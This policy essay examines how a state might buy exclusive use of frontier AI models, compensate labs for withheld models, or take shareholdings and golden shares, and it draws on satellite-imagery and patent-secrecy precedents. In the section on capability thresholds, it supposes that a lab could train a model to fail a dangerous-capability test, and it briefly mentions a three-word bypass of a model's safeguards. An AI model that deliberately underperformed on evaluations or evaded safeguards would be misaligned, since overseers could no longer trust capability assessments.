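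The restrictions may not hide much from Iran. Private Chinese companies were already selling data on the location of American bases, according to 72news.ru's *Planet Labs продлила ограничения на спутниковые снимки Ближнего Востока*. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, told reporters that China can easily supply pictures of the same places, NEWSru.co.il reports. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, argues in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the policy affects what Americans can learn about the war more than it affects the battlefield. Officials could answer that even a few hours' delay protects moving troops and that Chinese pictures may be slower or less complete, but no public evidence settles the question.

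### What it would cost to buy out a lab

In 2001 the mapping agency could close the whole American market with one contract. A state that bought sole use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have lost its advantage about 11 weeks later, when OpenAI had a comparable model, unless it paid OpenAI as well.

If a fifth of revenue depends on the newest model, as assumed earlier, Anthropic would need about $1.1 billion a month to cover its lost sales, and OpenAI, with a run rate of $50 billion, would need about $0.8 billion. The total of $1.9 billion a month is a thousand times the price of the Ikonos rights, before adjusting for inflation. Google, Meta and SpaceX could then ask for payment too, and any of them could end the state's exclusivity by refusing a deal. The state could not buy exclusivity from a Chinese lab that releases its weights for free.

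The Ikonos deal was cheap partly because Space Imaging withheld pictures of only one region and could still sell pictures of the rest of the world. A lab that withholds its newest model loses all the customers for that model, whatever they wanted it for. It would lose far less by withholding a single use. If the banned use brought in 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the July run rate, replacing that revenue would cost about $54 million a month. This assumes the lab can separate the dangerous skill from the rest of the model, which Amazon's three-word bypass of Fable's safeguards showed is hard to do.

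The clause also does not stop the lab's staff from leaving. Nearly all agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor are unenforceable in California, where most of the big American labs have their headquarters. Engineers who leave may not take code or confidential documents, but they keep their general skills and may have a good idea of which approaches failed. Engineers leaving Space Imaging, by contrast, could not have taken a satellite with them. The state could pay key people to stay for the length of the contract, which would cost little compared with the lost sales, but they could refuse.

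### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made exclusivity depend on how capable OpenAI's models were. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It also obtained rights to sell OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No one could say exactly when these valuable rights would end.

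*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) documents that OpenAI and Microsoft changed their test for AGI several times. Under a 2023 agreement, which the press reported in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until the panel verified AGI, and its licence to the models now ran through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. The deal also loosened the exclusivity (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI could serve US national security customers through any cloud company.

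The panel never had to rule on AGI in public. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged, and two months later they dropped the threshold. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

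OpenAI's wish to offer products on the cloud of Amazon, a Microsoft competitor, forced the change. Microsoft feared that this would breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Microsoft has done well without exclusivity. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that it took $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026 and still owned 24% of the company.

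### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

If exclusivity depends on a model's capability, the state and the lab will face the same argument over who judges that capability, and each will have a reason to judge dishonestly. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, because that would have freed it from Microsoft. A lab whose model becomes exclusive to the state at a threshold would want to declare the threshold met early if the payment were generous, and never if it were poor. It could also train the model to fail the test.

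Letting the state decide which models the clause covers is no better. It could declare every new model covered, or deny that a model was covered when it did not want to pay. If the NSA's classified test determined what a lab had to withhold, the lab could not check the result without cleared staff.

Accountants could estimate the $100 billion profit figure, but it measured business success rather than ability, and it would be useless for a model that the lab was not allowed to sell. An expert panel can assess ability directly, but somebody has to choose the experts, and they may disagree about a definition as broad as AGI's.

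A state would do better to agree with the AI lab on a narrow test before the lab trains the model. The test might count how many unknown flaws the model finds in a fixed set of programs. A cleared outside laboratory could run it and report within two weeks, and the AI lab could sell the model if no result arrived in time. The two sides would still have to renew the test often, because the programs could leak and a score that looks alarming this year might be ordinary next year.

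A lab's existing partners also complicate exclusivity. If the government had bought sole rights to OpenAI's next model, Microsoft would still have had a licence to OpenAI's models and products, so the government would have needed a deal with Microsoft too. Microsoft might also have asked for compensation for losing its share of the withheld sales, a share that press reports put at 20%. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to research expired sooner than its rights to products, and research included models intended only for research or internal use. OpenAI could perhaps argue that a model only the government uses counts as research, but a model sold to a ministry is hard to describe as internal.

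### When the only customer asks for a discount

A lab has the most bargaining power just before it signs an exclusivity clause. Once the lab has turned away its other customers, the state can offer less at the next renewal, which economists call the hold-up problem.

Suppose a lab could earn $100 million a month by selling a model on the open market, and the state offers $110 million a month to be the only customer for a year. The lab accepts, and during the year its customers move to a competitor. If the lab returned to the market, it would earn $20 million in the first month and climb back to $100 million over a year, averaging $60 million a month. The state knows this and offers $65 million a month for the second year, and the lab's best choice is to accept.

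Over the two years the lab receives $2.1 billion, compared with the $2.4 billion it would have earned on the open market, and it still has no other customers at the end. A lab that foresaw this would ask for at least $135 million a month in the first year. If the state agreed to that price, it would be compensating the lab in advance for the harm to its business.

The lab would also invest less. An upgrade might cost the lab $200 million, be worth $400 million to the state and be useless to anyone else. Both sides would gain if the state paid $300 million for it. But once the lab has built the upgrade, the state can offer $50 million, and the lab must accept or get nothing. The lab will therefore not build it unless the state commits to a price in advance.

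Depending on one buyer hurt satellite companies even without exclusivity clauses. Rowberg described the mapping agency's support for the industry in 2002 as "spotty", partly because of its funding limits. Space Imaging lost a major government contract in 2004, and a competitor soon bought it. The merged company, GeoEye, agreed to a takeover by DigitalGlobe in 2012 after the government cut back its purchases. None of this required bad faith by the government, because budgets and officials change.

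A lab can also put pressure on the state by raising its price at renewal, if the state has built its systems around the lab's model and trained its staff on it. The state can protect itself by keeping a second supplier, as the mapping agency did in 2003, but that weakens exclusivity because the second supplier must have something similar to sell.

### Minimum payments and expiry dates

A guaranteed minimum payment protects the lab if the state uses the model less than expected. Space Imaging's 2003 contract guaranteed it $120 million over the first three years, with a ceiling of $500 million over five, according to SpaceNews. Flight International reports that DigitalGlobe got an initial $96 million under the same programme. Both companies could still sell to other customers, so the guarantee added to their other income, but it would be the entire income of a lab that had only one customer.

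A minimum is worth little if the state can cancel it. The mapping agency could end the Ikonos deal at any time, and American agencies usually reserve the same right in their contracts. The lab therefore needs a payment that falls due when the exclusivity ends. In the example above, the lab earns $40 million a month less than before during the year its customers take to return, or $480 million in total. If the state has to pay that sum whenever it ends the contract or fails to renew on the old terms, returning to the market is worth as much to the lab as it was at the start. An offer of $65 million is then too low, and the state has to pay at least $100 million a month to keep the model to itself.

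A fixed expiry date costs the state less because it limits the damage to the lab's commercial business. After four months many customers will still be using the lab's older models, so the lab can refuse a bad renewal. The date is useless if the state can move it on its own. Very short terms suit a lab less well than they suited Space Imaging, which renewed month by month and could sell its satellite time again the next day, because a lab has to book computing power years ahead.

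The two sides could borrow a second trigger from the 2020 satellite rule, so that exclusivity ends when anyone else sells a comparable model. The state would stop paying for a secret that no longer exists, and the lab could return to the market before its customers had settled on other suppliers. They would again need someone to judge whether two models are comparable, but this is easier to judge than whether a model is AGI, because a tester can give both models the same tasks.

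None of these terms protects a lab from pressure outside the contract. A state that must pay $480 million to leave can press the lab to waive the fee by hinting that the lab's export licences are at risk. The lab's best protection is to keep selling other products during the contract. Space Imaging could still sell images of the rest of the world when the Afghan contract ended, and a lab that keeps selling its general models will have customers, staff and investors who do not depend on the renewal.

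## Compensation for products a state keeps off the market

A lab agrees on a price before it gives anything up under an exclusivity clause, but if the government orders it to keep a product off the market, it has to ask for money afterwards. Under American law, inventors are entitled to compensation when the government withholds their patents, although the government has paid very few of them. A lab under an export order has no such entitlement, and a constitutional claim would probably fail.

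### The right to claim

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the government used against Davida and Nicolai in 1978, also lets inventors claim compensation for secrecy orders. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, an inventor can apply from the time the patent office tells them it would grant the patent if there were no secrecy order until six years after the patent issues. The inventor applies to the agency that asked for the order, and can claim for damage caused by the secrecy and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

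The agency that wanted the secrecy is therefore the first to decide what the secrecy cost. For the Act's first 27 years, it also did not have to renew its orders each year, because orders do not expire during a declared national emergency, and the one President Truman declared in 1950 kept them in force until March 1979.

Yearly renewal has not kept secrecy short since then. One laser-pointing invention, filed in April 1989, received its patent in June 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2015), a research group that obtains these records under freedom of information law. Orders can also remain in force after the information is declassified. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 aircraft. The company told the Air Force in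 1970 that the tiles would be ideal for some commercial antenna work, but that it could not tell most engineers they existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until February 1975.

At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures. The office had imposed 356 that year and lifted 40. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page evidently updated since, gives 6,543 for 2025, with 102 new orders and 30 lifted. The page is a weak source, but its total equals the official 2024 figure plus the new orders and minus the lifted ones.

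Most of these secrecy orders cover work the government paid for. Nestor (2026) calculates in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that about 15 a year have gone to private inventors, who may not know their work is sensitive. The list of subjects that can trigger a review is classified, but a 1971 edition, since released, included solar generators and inflatable boats.

Few inventors under secrecy orders claim compensation, and fewer receive it. Between 1945 and 1980 the Defense Department received 29 claims, which the House committee estimated at about one for every thousand secrecy orders. The department settled eight, and Congress paid a ninth inventor through a private bill. The department rejected ten, and the rest were pending or in court. The committee concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". Nobody seems to have published a full count since,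 and in 1980 neither the patent office nor the military's patent board kept track of payments.

The committee described two large settlements, both for radar inventions, with International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) and General Electric. Secrecy orders had covered the inventions from 1941 to 1945. ITT settled in 1961 for $1 million plus a licence worth up to $2.9 million over twelve years, and General Electric settled in 1977 for about $1.3 million. Both companies had the money to wait, and both sought compensation for the government's use of their radar during and after the war. Army lawyers told the committee that damage from secrecy itself was often a small part of such settlements.

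### The inventor who could not prove a loss

James Constant designed an automatic vehicle identification system. A secrecy order covered his patent application from May 1970 to August 1971, a period he believed was critical because competitors were developing similar systems. After the patent issued, he claimed compensation for profits from lost business opportunities, the expense of getting the order lifted, damage to his ability to compete, and delays in filing for patents abroad (Maune 2012, *Patent Secrecy Orders*).

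The government replied that Constant had not shown "actual damages". The Act does not use that phrase, but members of Congress had worried in 1951 about paying for speculative losses, and the court adopted the test. In 1982 Judge Seto rejected every part of the claim. Constant had sent proposals to various companies without winning a contract, and he had never built or tested the system before the order ended. No market for such systems had developed in the United States, so the timing of the order made no difference. Britain and France had granted him patents anyway. The Act did not cover his legal expenses.

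Constant argued that this test lets inventors sue but gives them no prospect of compensation. He had a point, because proving lost sales requires showing that customers wanted the product, and a secrecy order stops the inventor from telling them about it. Richard Weiss, who invented an aircraft wing surface that measures the forces on it, lost for a similar reason. According to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2008), an appeals court upheld his defeat in 2002 for lack of evidence about actual or potential customers. Seto's ruling was still reasonable on its facts, because a product that nobody bought after the secrecy ended would probably not have sold during it.

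Inventors do better when the government uses the invention, because a court can then calculate a royalty. Farrand Optical, which had developed a bombsight for the Army Air Corps, turned down a $30,000 offer in 1954 and won a ruling that it was owed royalties.

Delay is another obstacle. James Linick, who worked on steerable munitions, waited nearly three years without a substantive answer from the Army. When he sued, the government argued that he had not completed the claims process. The court disagreed and gave the Army 60 days to respond. Linick was seeking $2.5 million for orders on three applications, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Linick v. USA* (2012).

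Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple from Michigan, spent five years on the process before suing in 2014 over a secret method of protecting aircraft by spraying liquid behind them. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* reports that the government settled for $63,000, a rare payment. At its July 2026 run rate, Anthropic took in the same amount every half-minute.

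An AI lab could rarely use the Act, which compensates only patent applicants. A lab that did qualify would have better evidence than Constant, including working products, price lists and thousands of customers. But the claims process has taken years, and the lead that made the model valuable lasted about four months.

### What secrecy did to later invention

Two economic studies suggest that secrecy causes losses beyond those an inventor can claim. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, Daniel Gross (2019) examined about 11,000 patent applications that the United States ordered secret during the Second World War. The orders stopped the patent office from examining the applications and barred inventors from disclosing their work or filing abroad. They fell most heavily on fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Officials lifted nearly all of them at once when the war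 ended, so Gross could compare what happened to inventions and companies that had spent different lengths of time under secrecy.

He found that companies moved their patenting away from the technical fields in which they had received secrecy orders, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also restricted commercial use of the inventions and slowed later invention that built on them, but the programme seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. The results may not carry over exactly to peacetime, because military demand during the war was changing what companies invented anyway.

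The later study, *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023) by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues, covers the 1951 Act. It matched patents that had been under secrecy orders with similar patents that had not, and compared how often later patents cited each group. Inventions that spent five years under secrecy received about 45% fewer citations on average, and citations did not recover after the orders ended. Some of the gap may reflect differences that the matching missed, since military inventions may interest fewer people. But a delay in citations alone would not easily explain a lasting gap.

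Gross's result on companies is the more awkward one for a state thinking about paying a lab. A payment for sales lost between 1941 and 1945 would miss most of the harm to a company that then abandoned the field for fifteen years. The people who would have built on the invention have no claim to compensation. For AI, this group would include every software company that might have made a product with the withheld model.

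A few months of secrecy would presumably do much less damage than five years, but neither study covers a business that releases a new product every four months.

### What the Constitution protects

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A taking can be a seizure or a rule that destroys the property's value, but courts find the second kind much less often.

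A lab's secrets count as property for purposes of compensation. To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data, which the agency could use to evaluate competitors' products and could partly disclose. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that disclosing them can be a taking. But Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Outside those years, it had submitted data without that promise in return for permission to sell.

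A right to compensation for disclosed trade secrets would help a lab if officials passed its weights or training methods to a competitor. It does little for a lab barred from selling its product, because a withholding order does not disclose the lab's secrets. The June 2026 executive order promises confidentiality similar to that of the 1972 law, but a court might give the promise less weight because labs cannot enforce the order.

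Court rulings on sales bans are discouraging for a lab seeking compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), dealers in Native American artefacts challenged a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including feathers they had lawfully owned before it. The Supreme Court found no taking because the dealers could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to look at them, and it regarded lost future profit as a weak basis for a claim. A lab that may use its model internally has kept more than the dealers did. In a 1992 case about beachfront land, the Court added that owners of property other than land should expect that a new rule might make that property commercially worthless.

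Even when the U.S. government seizes something outright, it normally pays the market value, not the profits the owner would have made. During the First World War it took farmland in Maryland from the Mitchell family, who grew and canned a special grade of corn there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1925 that they were owed nothing for the loss of the canning business.

One exception could help a lab. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball laundry in Omaha and ran it until 1946. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for any loss in the value of the customer routes as well as for the building and machines. This would be a lab's best precedent if a state took temporary control of its data centres and ran the models for itself. The government's lawyers would therefore prefer to restrict what the lab may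 do and leave it in charge of its data centres and models.

Courts give the government the most freedom when it restricts trade for reasons of foreign policy. In May 1994 President Clinton banned imports of Chinese weapons and ammunition, and officials revoked permits they had already granted. A group of importers sued, and in *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996) a federal appeals court ruled that they had lost no protected property because they had voluntarily entered a business that the government closely controlled from the start.

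A frontier lab can fairly say that its business was unlike the arms trade, since nobody needed a licence to sell a chatbot when Anthropic trained Fable 5. This argument gets weaker with each new model, because labs now start training knowing that an export order is possible.

The closest precedent goes against compensating a lab that loses its domestic market. In October 1942 the government ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to metals the war needed. The mines stayed shut until the middle of 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment.

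### Eighteen days in June, and Nvidia's chips

Under these rules, a court would make the government repay very little of Anthropic's loss from the June shutdown, which an earlier section estimated at between $0.12 billion and $0.64 billion in immediate sales.

| Loss | Would a court probably award it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to foreign customers | No | Companies have no protected right to foreign trade |
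| Sales to Americans | No | The order did not forbid them, and Anthropic stopped them because it could not check nationality |
| Customers who left for a competitor | No | The government did not take over the business, as it did with the laundry |
| Staff time spent on a new filter | No | The cost of complying with a rule is rarely a taking |
| Computing power promised to the government | Very unlikely | Anthropic presented the promise as its own proposal |

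The second row is Anthropic's best chance, since the company could argue that the order was a total ban in practice because nobody could obey it selectively. It would still have to show that 18 days without its newest products, while it kept selling the older ones, was a severe enough loss. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and told lower courts to weigh the length of such a ban along with other relevant factors.

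Anthropic's strongest complaint, that the Commerce Department had no power to issue the order, would be hard to use in a claim for compensation. A company that seeks compensation for a taking generally has to accept that officials had authority to act. If they had none, the usual remedy is a ruling that cancels the order, and this order ended before any court could rule. A claim for negligence or for interference with Anthropic's contracts would face exceptions in the law that allows people to sue the federal government for injuries.

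Nvidia's experience with the H20, a chip it designed for China to comply with earlier export rules, suggests that much larger losses also go unpaid. After the licence requirement of April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. This was $1 billion less than it had first predicted, because it could reuse some materials. It also reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of chips that quarter. The government paid no compensation, and Nvidia is not known to have asked for any. (Washington later agreed to license the chip in return for a share of the revenue, an arrangement the next section covers.)

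Nvidia's unsold chips kept some value, and that summer it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China. An AI lab kept off the market for four months could not recover lost sales this way, because it cannot store its model's answers and sell them later.

An inventor whose patent is withheld under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 has a right to claim compensation but usually gets nothing. A company under an export order has no such right and also gets nothing. The difference would matter more if Congress extended the Act's right to compensation to AI models, but that would require a better test than "actual damages".

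### Pricing a product that nobody has bought

A state could choose to pay a lab without being required to, whether out of fairness or to keep the lab in business. It would then have to decide how much to pay.

Sales forecasts are unreliable even for models a company is free to sell. OpenAI fell well short of its own outlook in the autumn of 2026, and a government accountant will not do better with a model that has never been released. The previous model's sales offer a starting point, but a new model can disappoint customers or double a company's market share.

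According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Pentagon has sometimes taken the view that an inventor suffers no damage if the invention was meant only for the government and the government doesn't use it. On this reasoning, a lab that built a model purely for intelligence work would have no loss to compensate if the agency never used it.

One way to avoid forecasting a withheld model's revenue is to set the compensation after the model has gone on sale. Suppose the state withholds a model for four months, and the model then earns $0.8 billion a month in its first four months on sale. The state would owe the lab $3.2 billion. This is probably too little, because competitors will have caught up by then, and the same model might have earned $1.1 billion a month, or $4.4 billion in total, while it had no equal. The two sides could agree beforehand on a mark-up based on how quickly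 the lab's earlier models lost sales to rivals. The method does not work if the model never goes on sale.

### Paying for danger

The lab usually knows more about its model than the state does, and compensation gives it a reason to exploit that advantage. Suppose half of all new models would earn $1.1 billion a month and half would earn $300 million, and only the lab knows which kind it has. The state offers the average, $700 million a month, to keep a model off the market. Labs with strong models refuse because they can earn more from the public, while labs with weak ones accept, so the state pays $700 million to replace $300 million of sales.

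Compensation also affects how a lab reports danger. Without it, a lab has a reason to understate an alarming capability. If the state pays in full, a lab with a disappointing model has a reason to exaggerate the danger and collect money for a product customers did not want. The government would have to test the claim itself, and its testing centre is small. Partial payment reduces both incentives. If the state covers, say, 80% of the loss, a lab that reports its loss honestly never profits from withholding, though it still has some reason to understate the danger.

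The state and the lab can avoid part of this problem by agreeing on a price before training begins, when the lab doesn't yet know how good the model will be. Advance purchase commitments work in roughly this way. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorized it, and nothing if they didn't.

For AI, the state would buy an option. It would pay the lab a modest fee for the right to withhold its next model for up to four months if an agreed test shows that the model has some dangerous skill. If it used the option, it would pay the lab another $1.1 billion for each month the model was withheld. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected cost is up to $440 million plus the fee. The lab could tell investors about the arrangement in advance, which would ease some of the disclosure problems of a secret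 order.

One existing route for such a commitment is Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president make purchase commitments for products essential to national defence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the president must personally determine that the product is essential and that this is the most cost-effective way to get it, and the money comes from a limited fund unless Congress adds more. Two Title III awards in the spring of 2020, for masks and vaccine supplies, totalled $271 million, which would replace about a week of Anthropic's lost sales. Congress would have to fund anything longer, and officials cannot lawfully promise money it has not provided.

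### An outside valuer

Maune proposes that a Patent Compensation Board, rather than the agency that ordered the secrecy, decide what an invention is worth. The board would be modelled on the arrangements for nuclear inventions under the Atomic Energy Act. It would set a reasonable royalty based on the invention's usefulness, novelty and importance, and add what the inventor had spent developing or acquiring it. It would pay whether or not the government used the invention, and inventors would no longer have to prove actual damages. He thinks this would cost little because so few people claim compensation.

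Development cost is an attractive basis for compensation for AI because accountants can check it, but it is a bad measure of what a model is worth. A lab that wasted a billion dollars of computing power would receive more than one that reached the same result cheaply. Labs also share costs between models, so a board would have to decide how much of a lab's computing bill belonged to the withheld model and how much to its other products.

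Cost could still set a floor. A lab that recovered what it had spent on training would at least be able to try again.

*Patent Buyouts* (1998), by the economist Michael Kremer, proposes that governments buy useful patents and release them to everyone, using sealed auctions to set the price. Companies that understand the technology bid, and the government pays the inventor a price based on their bids. The government usually keeps the patent, but occasionally, at random, it lets the highest bidder have it, which gives companies a reason to bid sincerely. Competing labs would be excellent judges of a withheld model's value, but they would have to examine it, and the occasional winner would receive it. That defeats the purpose if the state wants to keep the capability from everyone. The auction could work for an ordinary model that the state wants to buy. For a secret one, the best available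 valuer is probably a small board with security clearances, whose members would need to come from outside both the lab and the agency.

Who pays compensation affects how carefully the state uses its secrecy power. Under the 1951 Act, an agency that settles a claim pays for it. If the inventor goes to court and wins, the money usually comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing federal account for court awards, so an agency that orders secrecy and refuses to settle may pay nothing. A scheme for AI would restrain officials better if the agency had to pay from its own budget every month the order lasted.

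### Users, reputation and position

Even if the state pays the right amount on time, the money does not make up for all the harm to the lab. The lab has to win back customers, and it loses what it would have learned from them. Users find faults that the lab's testers miss and put models to uses nobody planned, so a lab knows much more about how to improve its next model after four months of sales.

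A lab attracts researchers partly through the reputation it gains from having the best public model. Government compensation doesn't replace that reputation, particularly if the lab isn't allowed to explain what the money was for. The companies Gross studied were legally free to return to their old fields after 1945, but most of the effect he measured came after the secrecy ended.

Payments can cover some of the loss if they continue after the restriction ends. In the previous section's example, a lab needed $480 million to get through the year in which its customers came back. A state could owe a similar sum after any withholding order, paid in monthly amounts that shrink as the lab's sales recover. This sum would be easier to calculate than the loss during secrecy, because the lab would by then have real sales to compare with those of its older models. The state could also make up for lost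 users by giving several thousand cleared staff access to the withheld model and letting the lab keep what it learns about general faults, though a classification officer would have to approve each lesson before it reached the commercial team.

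## State shareholdings and revenue shares

A state that owns part of a lab loses money whenever it keeps the lab's products off the market, without anyone having to file a claim or agree on a price. In theory, this loss could restrain officials better than compensation that they can refuse to pay. Most supporters of government stakes in AI companies want to give the public a share of the profits, but their proposals would also give the state a financial interest in sales. The strength of that interest would depend on the size of the stake.

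### The proposals of 2026

The precedent was Intel, where the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of promised but unpaid federal support into a 9.9% stake in August 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, and Trump said he "should have asked for more", Malay Mail (2026) reported.

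On 5 June reporters asked President Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies too. He described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and said he had talked to all the big companies. He also said Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026).

OpenAI had been promoting a similar idea. White House officials had discussed it with Sam Altman for more than a year, according to a CNBC report cited in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to households. In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a 5% stake in each leading lab, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Wants All AI Companies To Give The US Government* (Moon, 2026).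 At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion.

Households would not get much from a 5% state shareholding. Stakes of that size in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth about $160 billion at the companies' most recent valuations. A fund that paid out a twentieth of that annually could send every American about $24 a year.

The July report came days after OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over the risks of AI models and the division of profits. No source shows that OpenAI offered shares in return for permission to sell, and the talks about shares began long before the restriction. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed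 Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger public share through a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. He estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). The fund could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies. The payments would come from dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill would still need the president's signature.

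By early December 2026 the US government was not known to own any part of OpenAI or Anthropic. In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The White House's published account of its 3 December meeting with the labs, as relayed by CNA, contains nothing about shareholdings. Trump is now reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia. *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (The Business Times) reports that he had not raised the idea with the company. Nvidia has no unpaid federal grants to convert into shares.

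### What a 5% stake does to a security decision

On the assumptions used earlier, withholding Anthropic's newest model for six months would cost the company about $6.5 billion in revenue. A state with a 5% stake would bear about $0.33 billion of that loss, and less once the lab had cut its costs. The Pentagon spends $0.33 billion in about three hours, based on a US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion a year.

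Withholding the model loses the lab $1.1 billion a month, and the state's share of that loss is about $54 million. An official who thinks sole use of the model is worth $100 million a month would therefore still withhold it, although the lab loses eleven times as much as the country gains.

The government already has a larger financial interest in the labs' success than a 5% stake would give it, because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. For each dollar of profit a lab loses, the Treasury eventually loses up to 21 cents in tax, and a 5% stake would add about 4 cents to that loss. There is no sign that the lost tax made anyone hesitate in June.

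A stake in every lab would weaken the incentive further, because customers who lose one model usually buy another. Suppose Anthropic loses $6.5 billion and $4 billion of it goes to OpenAI. A state that owns 5% of both companies loses only $0.13 billion. If it owns 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it gains $0.2 billion by restraining Anthropic. Altman's version, with equal holdings in all the leading labs, at least avoids rewarding the state for restraining only one of them.

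Officials might care more about the share price than about lost revenue. If a six-month order cut Anthropic's $2 trillion value by a tenth, a 5% holding would lose $10 billion, which might matter to a president who boasts about his gains on Intel. But if the order were secret, the price would not fall until investors noticed the missing sales. Concern about the share price would therefore restrain officials least when orders are secret, and those orders are also the hardest to challenge.

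### Owning half

With half of the shares, the state would bear $3.25 billion of the six-month loss. It would gain from withholding the model only if sole use were worth more than about $540 million a month, rather than $54 million. This threshold still reflects only half of the lab's loss, because the other shareholders would bear the rest.

A government that owned half of an AI lab could hold back a model without an export order. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission appointed by the president would vote the shares, and Sanders says he wants the public to be able to prevent harmful AI developments. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the plan, points out that the bill would override company rules on issuing new shares. The commission could delay a model by opposing directors who wanted to sell it. Government control is one of the conditions for classifying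 information, and security officials might argue that a half stake put the lab's privately funded work under that control, though they could hardly argue this with a 5% stake.

The control that a stake brings also depends on the lab. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else through their special share, so ordinary shares would give the government a claim on profits but very little control. The bill's backers would also have to deal with that share.

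It is also unclear whether a state should think like an investor. The money it would lose by keeping a model secret usefully discourages officials from hoarding a capability for themselves, but it also gives them a reason to allow the sale of a dangerous model that they fear criminals will misuse. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow.

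### Control without ownership: the golden share

A golden share gives a state veto rights out of proportion to its stake. The US government got one in 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel. The president can block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or cutting promised investment. The share pays no dividends, so the state loses nothing as a shareholder when it uses the veto.

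The veto soon mattered. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly told the company that the president would use his powers to block the plan, and the company dropped it.

A golden share in a lab might let the government veto the release of model weights, a foreign takeover or the general sale of a new model. It would give officials a clear legal basis for a power that lacked one in June. The lab would benefit because the list of vetoes would be fixed in advance, and investors could read it before buying shares. The British government has held special shares in the arms maker BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce since the 1980s, mainly to limit foreign ownership, and both companies sell worldwide.

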